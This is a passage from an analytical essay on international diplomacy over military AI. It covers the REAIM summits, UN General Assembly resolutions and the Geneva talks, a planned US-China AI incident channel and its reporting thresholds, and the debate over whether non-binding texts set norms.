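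According to Jin, the United States did not want rules that might slow its deployment of new systems, and would rather write rules with its allies than with China. The concern about deployment is plausible, but the preference for allies fits the facts badly, because most of the states that endorsed the text are American allies and the United States still declined to join them. The Reuters report from the summit quotes no American official on the decision.

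Other states had reasons largely unrelated to AI. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern at the time that the United States might annex Greenland, and says the summit lost some momentum when the organisers postponed it from 2025. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment.

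No government appears to have said publicly that it stayed out because a rival did. The closest remark came from the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, who described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving very fast, but the Netherlands still endorsed the text. Governments may keep such reasons private, but a rival's absence would be a weak reason to refuse the text, because it doesn't limit anyone's capabilities.

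### The United Nations resolutions and the Geneva meeting

The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, 79/239 in 2024 and 80/58 in 2025. RSIS cites this sponsorship to reject the idea that the UN process drew states away from REAIM. It shows that the two sponsors wanted both forums to succeed, but other governments may still have preferred one to the other, and Li's statement suggests that China did.

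Resolution 80/58 led to "informal exchanges" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that individual states or organisations started the earlier discussions of military AI, whereas an overwhelming majority of the General Assembly voted for this one. According to the agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), UN officials opened the meeting by presenting the resolution and the secretary-general's report on military AI.

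*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the Geneva meeting. American forces had used an AI system called Maven Smart System to help choose targets in Iran earlier that year, so the participants heard about such systems without the government that had just used one in a war. Israel's absence from the November Conference creates a similar difficulty. The Geneva meeting was not meant to conclude a treaty, though, so the United States could not complain that others had already decided the outcome.

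The participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. The participants did not reach a consensus on any option, but most agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to think about next steps for the General Assembly to discuss that autumn.

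Russia and India both spoke at the UN meeting in Geneva, though neither had endorsed the 2026 summit text, *Pathways to Action*. The Indian ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. India's views on accountability are therefore close to those of the REAIM states. Singh also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries.

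GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the Geneva talks could grow into a permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives together, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. So far the UN process has produced resolutions, a report and one meeting. The United States endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 but did not attend the Geneva talks in 2026, so it is now less involved in these initiatives.

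### The vote on AI and nuclear weapons

In 2025 the General Assembly also adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. China and the United States did so despite Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

The simplest explanation, and roughly the one RSIS gives, is that these governments accept the principle but do not want states without nuclear weapons to set conditions for them. The American position may also have changed when Trump replaced Biden. Nearly universal participation in the General Assembly did not help much, because the resolution passed without support from any of the nine states whose arsenals it concerned.

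The 2024 statement involved only two of those nine states, but both could act on it. There is no public evidence that either government changed anything because of it. Its main practical value is probably that officials in both countries can cite a president's words against a proposal to automate a launch decision.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as well as a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

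The American and Chinese statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text kept "AI", though China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference in terms is harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology.

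The bigger gap is in how the channel would work. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, the announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts describe what the two governments still need to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country first needs rules requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents to its own government. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they probably need technical staff to run the channel. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows why the domestic rules matter, since governments could not have used a hotline to warn each other until OpenAI told one of them about it.

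The experts also suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold would do more to prevent false suspicions of espionage, because an intruder can alarm a ministry without doing any damage. But it would also generate more messages, and each one might reveal something about a company's unreleased models.

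Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still expects that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure.

### What happened in November

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be more useful than another statement of principle, because engineers can try the methods out.

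Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

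These promises differ: the first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while a general could keep the second by approving an operation and then letting machines choose every target in it. China's published account, as Global Times reports it, mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions, so the military part relies on Bessent's description.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he did not specify what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

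It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Both governments could count the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange, since the presidents discussed AI there and Bessent had linked the meeting to the dialogue beforehand. But the accounts of the summit describe no separate session at which officials compared testing methods or agreed on how to run the incident channel. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted soon after the meeting that the White House had not yet released its own account.

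The talks continued despite a new dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China objected, but Xi still met Trump and spoke about cooperation on AI safety. Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". That seems right for a modest measure, and the episode is some evidence that two rivals can discuss accidents without first resolving their dispute over chip restrictions.

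Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia that week, in the first meeting of all three. They agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. If the United States and China wanted to extend their 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons to Russia, those discussions would be an obvious place to try.

### Whether texts without the main powers set norms

One view is that texts such as *Pathways to Action* shape behaviour even when the strongest states stay out. RSIS does not think their absence makes REAIM irrelevant, because middle powers started the process and can keep it going. States that write the first detailed standards may also influence everyone who later needs them.

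Some of REAIM's practical results support this view. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, points to the regional consultations of 2024 and 2025, which brought the subject to governments that had not worked on it much. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, with collaborators from Microsoft and Hitachi America. The guidelines could also matter for governments that never endorsed anything, because a company that has to keep test records for 45 governments may find it easier to keep them for every customer.

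The opposing view is that such texts mainly record who already agrees. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the summit's recommendations with the expert commission's long list of AI systems that armed forces already use, and concludes that diplomacy lags far behind. She also quotes Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, who said the rule that a human must trigger each weapon was outdated even for conventional systems. The Netherlands is one of REAIM's founding states, and many people would expect such a summit to defend that rule.

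The pattern of endorsements also fits this second view. The United States and China both endorsed the general text of 2023, but both had left by the time endorsers were asked to adopt specific practices. Neither seems to have faced any consequences for leaving. If the earlier texts had created a strong norm, we would expect at least one of the two governments to have felt a need to justify its decision. Most of the states that remained are European, and many of them already reviewed new weapons for legality before REAIM existed. As Von Stein warned about treaties, good behaviour by the endorsers would not show that the text caused it.

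It is too early to rule out an effect, though, because governments take years to change how they buy and test weapons. An effect would be easiest to see in states that had few such rules before, perhaps Ghana, Panama or Senegal. If these states appoint responsible officials and begin legal reviews over the next few years, while similar states that did not endorse the text do neither, REAIM will have changed what governments do.
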